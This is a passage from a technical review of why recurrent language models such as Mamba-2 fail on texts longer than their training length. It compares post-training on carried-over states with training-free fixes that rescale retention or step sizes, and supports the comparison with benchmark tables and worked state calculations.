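A change of design can preserve length generalisation under ordinary pretraining. Mamba-3's predictions are steadier than Mamba-2's on long web text. Lahoti and colleagues trained both models on the same text at the same training length, so better data or longer training sequences cannot explain the difference.

Mamba-3 was also better than Mamba-2 at finding an item planted in a text of 4,096 tokens. It scored 88% against 62% on the simplest version of the task, and 51% against 12% on a harder version. Mamba-3 had scored 95% on the harder version at 2,048 tokens, so its accuracy fell by nearly half when the length doubled. Its steady predictions on web text are therefore better evidence of length robustness than of length generalisation.

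Several parts of the design changed at once, including the update rule and the scaling of the vectors that write to and read from the state, so the comparison does not identify the cause. Even the position of a single normalisation step, which rescales a layer's values to a standard size, can have a large effect. Lahoti and colleagues added this step to hybrid models that combined Mamba-3 with attention layers. On the harder version at 4,096 tokens, the score rose from 9% to 98% with the step before the layer's output gate, but only to 49% with the step after it. On the simplest version, placing the step after the gate worked better.

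*Fixed State, Long Reach* (2026) compares architectures under a different kind of training. Its models use block diffusion: they write a text in blocks of 32 tokens, and fill in the tokens within each block several at a time. The paper trained three such models with about 3 billion weights on 300 billion tokens, in sequences of 1,024. One used attention, one used Mamba-2 layers that read each block in both directions, and one mixed the two. Their accuracy in passkey retrieval was:

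| Length of text | Attention | Hybrid | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| 2,000 | 12% | 53% | 76% |
| 4,000 | 2% | 38% | 32% |
| 8,000 | 0% | 23% | 24% |
| 16,000 | 0% | 2% | 22% |

Nearly all of Mamba-2's 22% passkey accuracy at 16,000 tokens comes from retrieving recent passkeys. The test placed the passkey at five depths, and the model found 99% of those at the most recent depth, which accounts for about 20 points of the average. Accuracy at the other four depths was only about 3%. At this length, the model therefore has length robustness but almost no length generalisation.

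Even so, it did better than the public Mamba-2 models, which fail to retrieve even recent passkeys at such lengths. Its state is smaller, at about 4.6 million values, but the threshold formula would still require training sequences of about 19,000 tokens, and it was trained on sequences of 1,024. The training objective may explain the difference. *Fixed State, Long Reach* calculated the loss only on hidden tokens in one 32-token block per sequence, so at most 9 billion of the 300 billion tokens served as prediction targets. If models lose length robustness through too much training on short texts, this one may not have had enough prediction targets to lose it.

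## Post-training Mamba-2 on carried-over states

Mamba-2 may fail on long text because it was trained only on the states that arise within 2,048 tokens of an empty memory. If so, training it from other starting states should help, even without longer sequences. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu tested this on the public models with 370 million, 780 million and 1.3 billion weights. They kept the architecture and sequence length the same, but replaced the zero state that normally precedes the first token.

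### The term that a starting state adds

Call the starting state h_(-1), since it comes just before h_0, the state after the first token. For one head of Mamba-2, the first two updates are

h_0 = α_0 h_(-1) + B_0 x_0

h_1 = α_1 h_0 + B_1 x_1 = α_1 α_0 h_(-1) + α_1 B_0 x_0 + B_1 x_1

Each further token multiplies everything so far by its retention strength and adds one new contribution. After token t, the state and the output are therefore

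h_t = Σ (α_(s+1) … α_t) B_s x_s + (α_0 … α_t) h_(-1)

y_t = C_t Σ (α_(s+1) … α_t) B_s x_s + C_t (α_0 … α_t) h_(-1)

where the sums run from s = 0 to t. The sum in each line is what the head would compute from a zero start, and the starting state adds only the last term.

The starting state's contribution fades at a rate that depends on the head. With a steady retention strength of 0.99, less than 1% of the starting state remains after 500 tokens, while at 0.9999, 81% remains after 2,048. A starting state therefore disturbs slow-forgetting heads for the whole training sequence, but faster-forgetting heads only near the beginning.

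When the initial state is zero, the term vanishes, so training never penalises a head for retaining what came before the sequence. When the initial state is non-zero and useless for prediction, the term adds an error to the outputs. Training can reduce that error by lowering the retention strengths or by changing C_t so that it no longer reads out the old contents.

The head from the earlier example adds 1 to its state at every token and has a retention strength of 0.9999. Starting from zero, its state reaches 1,852 after 2,048 tokens. If each later sequence starts from the previous one's final state, the second ends at 0.815 × 1,852 + 1,852 = 3,361, the third at 4,590 and the fourth at 5,592. The state would also reach 5,592 after 8,192 tokens of continuous text, so four short sequences take it through the same range as one long one.

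### Four ways to choose the starting state

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu compared four procedures, each of which produces more realistic starting states than the one before.

To start training from random noise, the program draws each number in the starting state independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a fixed standard deviation σ, the same for all layers and heads. The right σ has to be found by trial. On the smallest public model, too little noise had no effect and too much made predictions worse. Tests start from a zero state instead, because a noisy start badly harms predictions of the first tokens.

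**Fitted noise.** Here the noise has a separate mean and variance for each head, based on the final states h_T of the training sequences. After each batch, the program updates both:

μ ← 0.9 Mean(h_T) + 0.1 μ

σ² ← 0.9 Variance(h_T) + 0.1 σ²

It then draws each number in the head's next starting state independently from a normal distribution with that mean and variance. In the 1.3-billion-weight model, two values summarise the 8,192 numbers in each head's state. Because the final states came from runs with noisy starting states, the fitted mean and variance can rise towards those of texts much longer than 2,048 tokens.

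In state passing, each training sequence starts from the final state of an unrelated sequence. The program shuffles the training text, so it can reuse the final states of the previous batch. With a probability of 10%, it starts from a zero state instead, so that the model still works on text with nothing before it.

**Truncated backpropagation through time.** This method splits a long text into chunks and starts each chunk from the final state of the previous one. Backpropagation, which calculates how each weight should change by tracing errors back through the network, stops at the chunk boundary. In practice, the only difference from state passing is that the text stays in order, so the carried-over state can contain useful information.

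Under state passing, the model never reads a sequence longer than 2,048 tokens, but its states reflect far more text. Each sequence usually starts from the final state of an earlier one, so states build up over chains of sequences. With a 10% chance of a reset before each sequence, the chain behind a final state averages ten sequences, or about 20,000 tokens. Once training is well under way, about one final state in five comes from a chain of at least 32,768 tokens, and about one in 760 from a chain of at least 131,072.

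### Results after 100 steps

The peak learning rate was a tenth of the one the same recipe uses for pretraining. After 100 steps, or 50 million tokens, the results were as follows:

| Starting state | 370 million weights | 780 million | 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Slight improvement | Failed | Failed |
| Fitted noise | Large improvement | Large improvement | Failed |
| State passing | Steady to 32,000 tokens | Steady to 32,000 | Steady to 32,000 |
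| Truncated backpropagation | Steady to 32,000 | Steady to 32,000 | Steady to 32,000 |

Plain random noise worked as a starting state for the smallest public model, given a suitable σ. The larger the model, the more realistic its starting states had to be. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu suggest in their companion post that the numbers in a large model's state depend on each other in complicated ways. Independent draws can reproduce the average and spread of a head's values, but not any relations between them.

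This ordering supports the unexplored states hypothesis. All four procedures used the same number of steps and differed mainly in how closely the starting states resembled real ones. If any disturbance of the state were enough, random noise should have worked about as well as state passing.

The ordering also fits Chen and colleagues' over-retention account. A real state is full of old contents that later readings pick up, whereas independent noise is spread over all directions, so any one reading picks up little of it. Training on real states would then give the model a much stronger signal to forget.

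It is also hard to conclude much from the equal success of state passing and truncated backpropagation. Only truncated backpropagation lets the model learn from earlier parts of the same text. But the comparison used perplexity, which barely changes when a model uses distant information, so it could have missed any advantage from this.

### Longer runs and other architectures

After 500 steps of state passing, Mamba-2's predictions stayed steady up to 128,000 tokens. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu then applied the method to three other recurrent designs. The public first-generation Mamba needed 1,000 steps. Gated linear attention (GLA), pretrained on sequences of 512 tokens, needed 500.

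Pretraining an RWKV-6 model with 70 million weights on 256-token sequences made it fail on longer text, and post-training with state passing on 250 million tokens fixed this. That was 0.7% of the 35 billion tokens used in pretraining, about eight times the share that Mamba-2 needed.

These results make it unlikely that the failure comes from a fault specific to Mamba-2. They also show that long pretraining on short sequences easily produces the same failure in other recurrent models. Wang had already trained small Mamba models on carried-over states from the start. The new finding was that brief post-training on such states also corrects models that have already been pretrained, even when the states come from unrelated text.

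### Tests that require distant information

Since steady perplexity shows only length robustness, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu ran three further tests, but the models had very different training beforehand, and only some of them can reveal an ability latent in the public weights:

| Test | Model | Training before the test | Bearing on latent ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BABILong, few-shot | Public, 780 million weights | State passing or truncated backpropagation on ordinary text | Direct |
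| BABILong, fine-tuned | The same | The above, then training on the task | Weaker |
| Passkey retrieval | Public, 370 and 780 million | 1,000 steps on the task, with fitted noise | Weaker |
| Copying | New, 45 million | From scratch on the task, with state passing | None |

BABILong hides the facts of a simple story in a long stretch of other text and then asks a question about them. In the few-shot version, the prompt contains some worked examples and the model gets no training on the task. Models post-trained with state passing or truncated backpropagation did much better than the public model on this version, and Buitrago Ruiz and Gu describe performance as reasonable up to 256,000 tokens. They also fine-tuned all the models on the task for one pass through the data, starting from the usual zero state, and the post-trained models kept their advantage.

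The few-shot result is the best evidence that post-training brought out more than length robustness, but the scores are not broken down by how far back the facts lie. The public Mamba-2 models fail on long text even when the relevant sentence is recent, so a model that merely stopped failing on recent sentences would also score higher.

In the passkey experiment, the training texts were 2,048 tokens long and hid the key at a random depth. The loss counted only the key's digits. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu used fitted noise as the initial state because state passing would start each sequence from the state left after the model had output an earlier key, which is an unnatural starting point. Models trained this way solved the task on texts at least twice as long as models with standard fine-tuning could, and the 780-million-parameter model had perfect accuracy at 256,000 tokens.

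The key was never more than 2,048 tokens from the question in training, so the model had no practice in retaining one for 100 times as long. But the filler repeats the same few sentences, so a model could learn a rule specific to this task, such as "write digits strongly and ignore the filler", that would work at almost any length. The 1,000 training steps, at half a million tokens each, contained about 244,000 examples to learn it from. The public model could already find passkeys in texts of 8,000 tokens, so it did not first learn retrieval in post-training, but it may have learned to retrieve over longer distances.

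The models in the copying experiment started from random weights, so the result is not evidence about the public weights. They were trained on a million sequences of 50 to 100 characters, then tested on copying sequences of 300. State passing raised the share of correct characters from 0.27 to 0.47 (standard deviation 0.11).

A later rerun makes that gain harder to interpret. *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* trained models of the same size on five million examples without state passing. They got 43% to 46% of the characters right at length 300, depending on whether weight decay was used, so more examples seem to produce the same improvement. The results also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 13 to 15 points. None of these models copied a whole sequence of length 200 without error.

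### Whether further training alone would have worked

The control is to train Mamba-2 for the same number of steps from ordinary zero states. Without this comparison, the extra text or the lower learning rate might explain the improvement. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu report it for passkey retrieval but not for the perplexity results.

The 1.3-billion-parameter model was also trained for 100 further steps with random noise and another 100 with fitted noise, and neither run fixed its length generalisation. Extra training alone was evidently not enough, unless harm from the noise cancelled out its benefit.

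*Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* supplies a cleaner control for the largest model. Besides the dropout run on the public 1.3-billion-weight Mamba-2, it included plain runs of the same length, all on sequences of 2,048 tokens. It then tested the models on the simplest needle-in-a-haystack task, which is a form of passkey retrieval:

| Further training | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 | 32,000 |
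|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Plain, with weight decay | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Plain, without weight decay | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Dropout | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| Dropout that preserves variance | 100% | 100% | 45% |

The plain runs used twice as much text as the 500-step run of Buitrago Ruiz and Gu, and a peak learning rate five times as high, yet retrieval did not extend at all. With weight decay, however, the score on questions about 16,000-token documents rose from 4.5 to 9.2, while the score for learning from examples in a prompt of that length fell from 4.0 to 1.5. The text also came from a different collection, and the study did not measure what state passing would have achieved under the same conditions. Even so, these results make it very unlikely that more training on short text repaired Mamba-2.

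The dropout runs are hard to reconcile with a strict version of the unexplored states hypothesis. Every training sequence started from a zero state and ended at 2,048 tokens, so the model never trained on the states of a long text, but it could still retrieve a passkey from 16,000 tokens. Training on those exact states therefore can't be necessary for this test. Dropout may have made the model less specialised in the states it trained on, or made those states more varied by randomly blanking inputs to each layer.

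### How the states changed

Measurements by Buitrago Ruiz and Gu suggest that post-training stops long texts from producing unfamiliar states, rather than teaching the model to read them. After state passing, the state of the 130-million-weight model no longer grows much past position 2,048, although it is larger than before at almost every position. In some of the heads that had drifted most, such as head 2 of layer 4 and head 4 of layer 6, the spread of values is sometimes even wider than in the public model, but it is steadier. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu conclude that the training changed how the model updates its state.

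It may seem strange that a state can become larger and more stable at once, but a bigger step size Δ would do exactly this. A tenfold increase in Δ would lower the retention strength of the example head from 0.9999 to about 0.999 and raise what it adds per token from 1 to 10:

| Tokens read | Original head | Head with ten times the step size |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 1,852 | 8,711 |
| 8,192 | 5,592 | 9,997 |
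| Limit | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The limit stays the same, but the second head gets most of the way to it within the training length. This is only a possible mechanism, since Buitrago Ruiz and Gu do not report step sizes or retention strengths after post-training. If it is the right one, post-training works largely by making the model forget faster, as Chen and colleagues would expect. Faster forgetting would also have a drawback, because at a steady retention strength of 0.999 almost nothing remains of a token after 8,000 more tokens.

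Effective Remembrance measures how much a prediction changes when the beginning of the text is cut off, and its change after state passing fits this explanation. In the public models, cutting the first 4,096 of 8,192 tokens altered the next-token probabilities almost completely, with a total variation close to the maximum of 1. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu suspect that a model that always starts from a zero state uses its first few tokens to move quickly away from it, and comes to depend on those tokens too much. After state passing, cutting only distant tokens had little effect, and the effect grew gradually as the cut moved towards the most recent ones.

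The curve for GLA has a different shape. Tokens more than 512 positions back have little effect on the prediction, but those 512 back have a very large effect. GLA's training length was 512, so the way it handles context still seems tied to that length.

A model with low Effective Remembrance could still retain distant facts, because the measure is an average over ordinary text, where few predictions depend on them. For example, a model could retain a name from the first page and still have a curve close to zero there if the name seldom helped predict the next token.

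### Elicitation or acquisition

The strongest argument for elicitation is that state passing does not reward the model for using facts from more than 2,048 tokens back. The inherited state comes from an unrelated text, so it almost never helps, and the training rewards the model for keeping it from interfering. If the model nevertheless uses such distant facts afterwards, as the few-shot BABILong scores suggest, it probably relies on a way of storing and finding information that it had already learned over spans of up to 2,048 tokens.

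Backpropagation stops where one sequence ends and the next begins, so training cannot use an error in a later sequence to correct what the model stored in an earlier one. *Learning Length-Extrapolatable Recurrent Models* (Jiang, 2026) measured the effect of cutting gradients on a recall task, in which a recurrent model had to store pairs of items and give the right partner when asked. The model reached 96.3% accuracy with backpropagation over the whole 1,024-token sequence, but only 0.6%, which is about chance, when the gradients were cut every 128 tokens.

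Another of Jiang's tasks required the model to apply one fixed rule repeatedly, with a correct answer given at every step. In this task, gradients that crossed a boundary contributed only about 2% to the full gradient, because nearby errors were enough to teach the rule. Length robustness resembles this task because the model must handle its state the same way at every position, while remembering a particular fact for later resembles the recall task. State passing should therefore teach length robustness well but new long-range storage poorly. The comparison is imperfect because Mamba-2's gradients still covered 2,048 tokens and its pretraining had already taught it to store information over that distance.

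The case for elicitation is less clear for length robustness. The training used no new kind of text, and the starting states came from the model's own weights, so the model can have learned little new about language. But in the model with 1.3 billion weights, starting from noise with the right mean and variance was not enough, which suggests that training had to draw specific information from realistic states. All the weights were also free to change, unlike in the experiments with 13 trainable numbers, so the model could have learned a new update rule from the 50 million tokens.

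Whether the model acquired a new ability depends on how one describes the ability. The ability to predict ordinary text from recent context was already in the weights, but the ability to update the state so that it settles within 2,048 tokens apparently was not, at least in the heads that drifted. The post-trained model may never have learned to read the states that the public model reaches at position 100,000, because it no longer produces them.

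Two fairly simple experiments would narrow this down. The first would give the post-trained model a state that the public model produced from a long text. If the post-trained model predicted well from that state, post-training must have improved how the model reads states as well as how it updates them. The second would copy only the weights that set the step size from the post-trained model into the public one, much as Park and colleagues moved a module between copies of an image generator. If that kept predictions steady, the remaining weights already contained most of what the model needed.

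The speed of the improvement would also be useful evidence, but Buitrago Ruiz and Gu, who give results after 100 and 500 steps, don't show how it progresses within the first 100. Under state passing, the training loss measures how well the model handles an inherited state. Summing the loss's excess over its final value would approximate the excess description length of Donoway and colleagues. A sharp fall in the loss within five steps would favour elicitation much more than a gradual decline over all 100.

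### The 780-million-weight model and the forgetting threshold

The threshold formula of Chen and colleagues gives a training length of about 95,000 tokens for the 780-million-weight model, but 100 steps of state passing on 2,048-token sequences kept its predictions steady to 32,000 tokens. Counting each chain of inherited states as one long sequence doesn't explain the difference, because fewer than 1% of the final states would come from chains as long as 95,000 tokens.

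The perfect passkey score at 256,000 tokens agrees with Chen and colleagues' estimate of how much the state can hold. Their own model with 370 million weights came close to the same score, and they report that the longest text in which a model can find a passkey grows exponentially with the size of the state. A model with a state 1.5 times as large should therefore handle that length easily. The result conflicts only with the idea that a model must train on long sequences to use that capacity.

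### Later work on recurrent and hybrid models

Other researchers have since confirmed the failure, but not yet that state passing fixes it. *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* repeated the pretraining of an 85-million-parameter Mamba-2 on 1,024-token sequences, with three runs for each setting. With weight decay, predictions got worse almost as soon as the text passed the training length, and needle retrieval fell from 72% at 1,000 tokens to 31% at 2,000 and 1% at 4,000. Variance-preserving dropout raised retrieval to 76% at 2,000 tokens and 30% at 4,000, but with standard deviations above 20 points.

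Jiang's method for training on short sequences adjusts the strength of the gradient as it travels back through the sequence, rather than changing the starting state. Errors late in the text can then still correct what the model stored early on. Jiang tested the method on Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design that builds on Mamba-2. The models were trained from scratch on sequences of about 1,000 tokens, then had to recall pairs of items from the start of a sequence. At 128,000 tokens, the method raised accuracy from 26% to 42%.

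The effect on real text was tiny. A model with 123 million weights, trained on 4,000-token sequences, had a loss of 3.518 on books of 128,000 tokens, compared with 3.524 after ordinary training. The gain was about two and a half times as large on tokens that depend on distant context, though still small. Each figure comes from a single run, and Jiang chose the method's settings partly on the same test. Still, the results suggest that better gradients mainly help with distant information, which state passing leaves untrained.

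Adding attention layers doesn't remove the problem either. *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (2026) studied hybrids that combine GLA or Gated DeltaNet with attention layers that have no position encoding. These hybrids handled long text clearly better when the recurrent layers were limited to a sliding window of recent tokens and only the attention layers covered the whole text. Limiting the recurrent layers this way gives them length robustness without requiring length generalisation, which is close to the opposite of training the recurrent state to last.

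*StateX* (2025), which aimed to improve recall, used far more training than Buitrago Ruiz and Gu did. It enlarged the states of some layers fourfold in the public 1.3-billion-weight versions of GLA and Mamba-2, then trained the models on 10 billion tokens in sequences of 64,000. That is 40 times as much text as in the 500-step run, in sequences about 30 times as long. It used long sequences because earlier work had found that they improve recall. Less training might also have worked, but the goal was harder than keeping predictions steady, because the models had to retrieve many details from the text they had read.

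## Extending Mamba's range without training

Even brief training can add something new to a model's weights, so the case for a latent ability is stronger if Mamba can handle long text with its learned weights almost unchanged. Several groups have tried this by changing how fast the state fades, how strongly tokens enter it, or which tokens enter at all. Some of their methods make the model forget more and others make it forget less, yet both kinds improve its predictions.

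### Forcing Mamba-2 to forget

Chen and colleagues, who blame over-retention for the failure, changed the model only by multiplying every retention strength by 0.9999 and every insertion (the term B_t x_t, which writes a token into the state) by 0.75. They chose these values by measuring the loss on pretraining text of 32,000 tokens.

A factor of 0.9999 compounds because it applies again at every token. In a head with no other decay, 44% of a token's contribution remains after 8,192 further tokens and 4% after 32,768.

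The weaker insertions shrink old and new contents of the state alike, so they don't help recent tokens stand out from old ones. But each Mamba-2 layer also has a direct path from the current token to the output, and this path contributes relatively more when the state is weaker. The output then depends less on the state, which helps when the state is cluttered but hurts otherwise. On short text, the modified model with 370 million weights predicted worse than the original, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the weaker insertions.

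Their second method imitates a sliding window. Because the state is a weighted sum of everything read so far, a program can subtract the part that is more than r tokens old:

h_t^(r) = h_t − (α_(t−r+1) … α_t) h_(t−r)

The example head adds 1 at every token and has a retention strength of 0.9999, so its state is 4,590 after 6,144 tokens and 5,592 after 8,192. By then, 81.5% of the earlier 4,590 remains, or 3,740. Subtracting that from 5,592 leaves 1,852, the state the head would have reached by processing only the last 2,048 tokens. This method requires storing and updating a second, older state. It subtracts nothing until the text is longer than the window, so performance on short text should not drop.

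Both methods made the model's predictions on long text much better, and two tuned numbers, or one window size, are far too little information to have taught it that. They offer almost nothing towards length generalisation. With the factor of 0.9999, at most 0.14% of a token's contribution remains after 65,536 tokens, and the window removes old tokens from each layer's state entirely. (Some older information can still pass from layer to layer, since a recent token's representation in a higher layer already reflects what lower layers gathered before it.)

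### Dropping unimportant tokens

In *DeciMamba*, Ben-Kish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) agree with Ye and colleagues that first-generation Mamba models forget too fast. They measured the average distance from the last output back to earlier tokens, weighting each token by its influence on that output. In models with 80 million weights, this distance grew with the length of the text but fell steeply as a share of that length.

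DeciMamba shortens the text inside the model. A token with a small step size Δ barely changes the state, so DeciMamba scores each token's importance by its step size, averaged over a layer's channels. From a chosen layer onwards, it keeps only the highest-scoring tokens, usually about as many as a training sequence contained. For a model trained on 2,000-token sequences, it might keep 2,000 tokens out of 64,000. It needs the whole prompt in advance because it can't rank the tokens until it has all their scores.

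Ben-Kish and colleagues applied DeciMamba without any training to models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion weights. The larger model's perplexity on books was 9.2 at 2,000 tokens and over 100 at 8,000. With DeciMamba, it was 14.6 at 8,000 tokens, 17.2 at 20,000 and 27.4 at 80,000. That is a great improvement, but the model is still not length-robust, since its perplexity roughly triples between 2,000 and 80,000 tokens. An instruction-tuned version also got worse with length on LongBench, a collection of long-text tasks. Its score for answering questions about a single document fell from 26 on the shortest texts to 5 on the longest with DeciMamba, and from 18 to 2 without it.

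The best retrieval results needed fine-tuning. Ben-Kish and colleagues trained a model with 130 million weights, with and without DeciMamba, to find a passkey in 2,000-token samples of Wikipedia text. Without DeciMamba, the model found every key in samples of up to 8,000 tokens, 80% at 16,000 and none at 32,000. With DeciMamba, it found every key up to 128,000 tokens, wherever the key was. This shows length generalisation, at least for one conspicuous fact. But in one layer the step sizes marked the key's exact position, and the model may have learned to mark it through fine-tuning on the task.

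In a harder test, also after fine-tuning, the model had to pick the document that matched a query. It had trained with 11 documents at a time. With 100 documents, or about 20,000 tokens, DeciMamba raised accuracy from 6% to 37%, but with 160 documents accuracy was only 5%. Ben-Kish and colleagues also used fine-tuning for question answering over many documents and for the small model's perplexity tests on books.

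LongMamba, the method of Ye and colleagues, filters more selectively. It skips tokens only in the global channels, which reach back across the whole training length. If a token's step size is below a threshold, the program sets the retention strength to 1 and the insertion to 0, so the token leaves the state exactly as it was. The threshold rises with the length S of the text, so that the total fading matches what the channel underwent over the training length L:

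α′_1 α′_2 … α′_S ≈ α_1 α_2 … α_L

Five samples of ordinary training-length text were enough to set the thresholds. Ye and colleagues also had to choose a cut-off for which channels count as global. In Mamba-2 with 1.3 billion weights, a channel counts as global if it keeps more than 5% of its contents over the training length. In first-generation Mamba, the cut-off that worked best was 10^(−30), so even channels that keep practically nothing can count as global. The distinction between global and other channels may therefore matter less than the theory implies.

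LongMamba kept perplexity on books below 20 up to 60,000 tokens in both models, while the unmodified models' perplexity passed 40 soon after 10,000. On LongBench-E, a version of LongBench with more even text lengths, Mamba-2's average score rose from 8.2 to 17.3, though Ye and colleagues had tuned the cut-off on the same benchmark. Code completion, which depends heavily on nearby lines, improved from 23 to 43, but passage retrieval, where the model has to find a particular passage, improved only from 0.8 to 3.5. The method's strongest retrieval result, a rise from 0% to 73% at 32,000 tokens, comes from Zamba2, a hybrid whose attention layers may have done much of the retrieval. The Mamba-2 results are mostly evidence that LongMamba makes the model more robust to long inputs.

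### Scaling the step size

*MambaExtend* (Azizi, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the step size of every token by a factor s instead of removing tokens. This changes both forgetting and writing, because the retention strength becomes α_t^s and the insertion becomes s times as large. With s = 1/4, the example head reaches the same state after 8,192 tokens as it normally would after 2,048. The idea comes from position interpolation, which rescales token positions in transformers.

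A single factor for the whole model was not enough. At 32,000 tokens, the best one cut the perplexity of a first-generation model with 1.4 billion weights from about 268 to 23.5, but its perplexity at 2,000 tokens was 3.7. Azizi and colleagues therefore gave each layer its own factor, which makes 24 numbers for the smallest model and 48 for the two larger ones. To set them, a program nudged all the factors randomly up or down, compared the losses on 20 sample texts, and moved the factors in the better direction, 50 times over. The perplexities on the Pile were:

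| Model | Version | 2,000 tokens | 8,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, 130 million weights | Original | 7.06 | 6.22 | 444 | 46,592 |
| | MambaExtend | 7.06 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 5.72 |
| Mamba-2, 780 million | Original | 4.78 | 22.4 | 185 | 378 |
| | MambaExtend | 4.59 | 3.89 | 5.56 | 5.00 |

At 16 bits each, the 24 factors hold 384 bits, which is too little to teach a model to predict English from unfamiliar states. But Azizi and colleagues calibrated the factors separately for each length, on texts of that length. No single set of factors is known to work across the whole range, so the user has to know roughly how long the text will be. In terms of accessible support, the model had the ability only when it was given factors calibrated for the text's length.

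They also compared their method with truncated backpropagation through time, which trains on text in order and carries the states over. They used it to fine-tune all the weights of the 780-million-parameter Mamba-2 on 800 million tokens of books. Its perplexity on the Pile was then 4.92 at 32,000 tokens and 5.16 at 64,000, close to what recalibrating the step sizes with 48 factors had achieved. This is some of the best evidence that length robustness was latent, because changing all the weights added little beyond that recalibration.

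For passkey retrieval, Azizi and colleagues calibrated the factors on 4,000-token examples of the task, then tested 35 combinations of context length (1,000 to 64,000 tokens) and passkey depth. The smallest model succeeded in 23% of them with one factor per layer and 91% with one per channel (36,864 in all). Full fine-tuning of the same model gave 71%, but in the model with 1.4 billion weights it did slightly better than per-channel factors, at 83% against 80%. *MambaExtend* describes the method as training-free, but here it used backpropagation on examples of the task. The per-channel factors hold about 590,000 bits, so they could encode a learned rule for finding keys.

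On the same test, the 780-million-weight model scored 6% after truncated backpropagation and 91% with MambaExtend, but the comparison is unfair because only MambaExtend was tuned on the task. The original model scored 0%, even though the test included texts of only 1,000 tokens and Chen and colleagues found the model nearly perfect up to 8,000 tokens on their own version. The original model probably failed because of the test's format, so the 6% doesn't show that training on carried-over states leaves a model unable to retain a key.

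### Scaling the transition matrix

Lu and colleagues argue against adjusting the step size. They write the retention strength as exp(−A Δ_t), where A is the fixed number a from the earlier formula with its sign reversed. Multiplying A by a constant changes how fast the state fades without changing the insertions.

Their argument rests on a theorem about the size of the state after a very long text. Suppose one entry of the state has a constant retention strength λ and receives independent random inputs with variance Q. Its variance v then changes at each token according to

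v_t = λ² v_(t−1) + Q

and settles where v = λ² v + Q, which gives v = Q/(1 − λ²). If p(λ) describes how retention strengths are distributed over the entries, the expected squared norm of the state approaches

E‖h_∞‖² = E‖Bx‖² ∫ p(λ)/(1 − λ²) dλ

The factor 1/(1 − λ²) is about 5 at λ = 0.9, 50 at 0.99 and 5,000 at 0.9999, so a few slow-forgetting entries can account for nearly all of the state's size. In the paper's terms, these entries correspond to the large eigenvalues of the transition matrix, since the eigenvalues of a diagonal matrix are the numbers on its diagonal.

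The general formula is correct, but the version for evenly spread retention strengths contains a mistake in the integral. The factor multiplying E‖Bx‖² should be

ln[ (1 + λ_max)(1 − λ_min) / ((1 − λ_max)(1 + λ_min)) ] / [ 2(λ_max − λ_min) ]

The factor grows without limit as λ_max approaches 1, so the main conclusion still holds. Lu and colleagues also conclude that the state vanishes as retention strengths approach 0, but this doesn't follow, because the factor then approaches 1 and the state holds only the latest input.

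The theorem also explains less of the measured growth than it seems to. Under its assumptions, doubling the length of a text can at most double the squared norm, so the norm can grow by no more than 41%. Even if all the inputs were identical, the norm could only double. Yet the largest norm that Lu and colleagues measured on mathematical text rose fivefold between 2,000 and 4,000 tokens. Unless the longer samples contained unusual text, the inputs or step sizes must also have changed, perhaps because one layer's unfamiliar output disturbed the next. The smallest norm fell from 0.0030 at 2,000 tokens to 0.0005 at 64,000. Constant retention strengths can't explain that either, since they never make the expected norm shrink as a text gets longer.

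The simplest version of the method multiplies A by the same constant in every layer. Lu and colleagues tried factors of 2 and 3, both of which make the model forget faster, and report these perplexities on books for constant scaling:

| Model | Version | 2,000 tokens | 8,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, 1.4 billion weights | Original | 9.67 | 11.43 | 59.77 | 444 |
| | Constant scaling of A | 44.68 | 59.56 | 75.86 | 114 |
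| Mamba-2, 1.3 billion | Original | 9.52 | 25.49 | 634 | 1,479 |
| | Constant scaling of A | 11.12 | 12.47 | 12.85 | 13.22 |

They call constant scaling generally ineffective, which was true for first-generation Mamba. For Mamba-2, however, changing a single number nearly flattened the curve, though it made predictions on short text slightly worse. At 64,000 tokens, it did slightly better than LongMamba, which scored 13.55.

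Lu and colleagues then calibrated one factor per layer, using the MambaExtend procedure, and compared scaling A with scaling the step size:

| Model | Quantity scaled | 2,000 tokens | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, 1.4 billion weights | Step size | 4.69 | 3.55 | 5.31 | 1,648 |
| | A | 5.31 | 6.88 | 14.94 | 19.13 |
| Mamba, 2.8 billion | Step size | 4.25 | 5.25 | 87.00 | 60.00 |
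| | A | 4.44 | 8.94 | 12.75 | 40.00 |
| Mamba-2, 1.3 billion | Step size | 4.34 | 5.00 | 14.94 | 27.50 |
| | A | 4.38 | 3.28 | 4.03 | 4.72 |

For Mamba-2, scaling A worked much better on long text than scaling the step size. For the first-generation Mamba models, scaling the step size worked better at 16,000 tokens, but scaling A worked better at 64,000.

The calibrated and original figures may come from different text. At 2,000 tokens, the calibrated Mamba-2 has less than half the perplexity of the original, which seems too large an improvement for 48 factors to make within the training length. For the 1.4-billion-weight model, Azizi and colleagues measured perplexities of 14 to 16 on the same collection of books, but 3.5 to 7 on the Pile. Comparisons between the two calibrated methods are safer than comparisons with the original models, but they are still uncertain at 64,000 tokens, where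 the step-size method's perplexity of 1,648 is about 100 times what Azizi and colleagues reported for it.

For passkey retrieval, Lu and colleagues trained only the scaling factors, using 4,096-token examples. Mamba-2 had one factor per head, or 3,072 for the model with 1.3 billion weights. A model passed at a given length and depth only if it answered every example correctly. Scaling A worked better than scaling the step size for nearly all Mamba-2 models, and it was about as effective as fine-tuning every weight. For first-generation Mamba, scaling the step size worked slightly better in small models, as did scaling A in the largest. Although the models had again been trained on the task, success beyond 4,096 tokens shows some length generalisation. Because so few numbers were trained, most of what the task required was probably already in the models.

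LongBench offers a little evidence without passkey training. Scaling A raised the largest Mamba-2 model's average score from 8.8 to 15.0, while scaling the step size raised it to 13.6. The difference was clearest on two tasks that combine facts from several documents, where scaling A instead of the step size raised scores from 1.6 to 5.7 and from 6.0 to 11.2. The model may therefore have used more of the text, though it still answered most questions wrongly.

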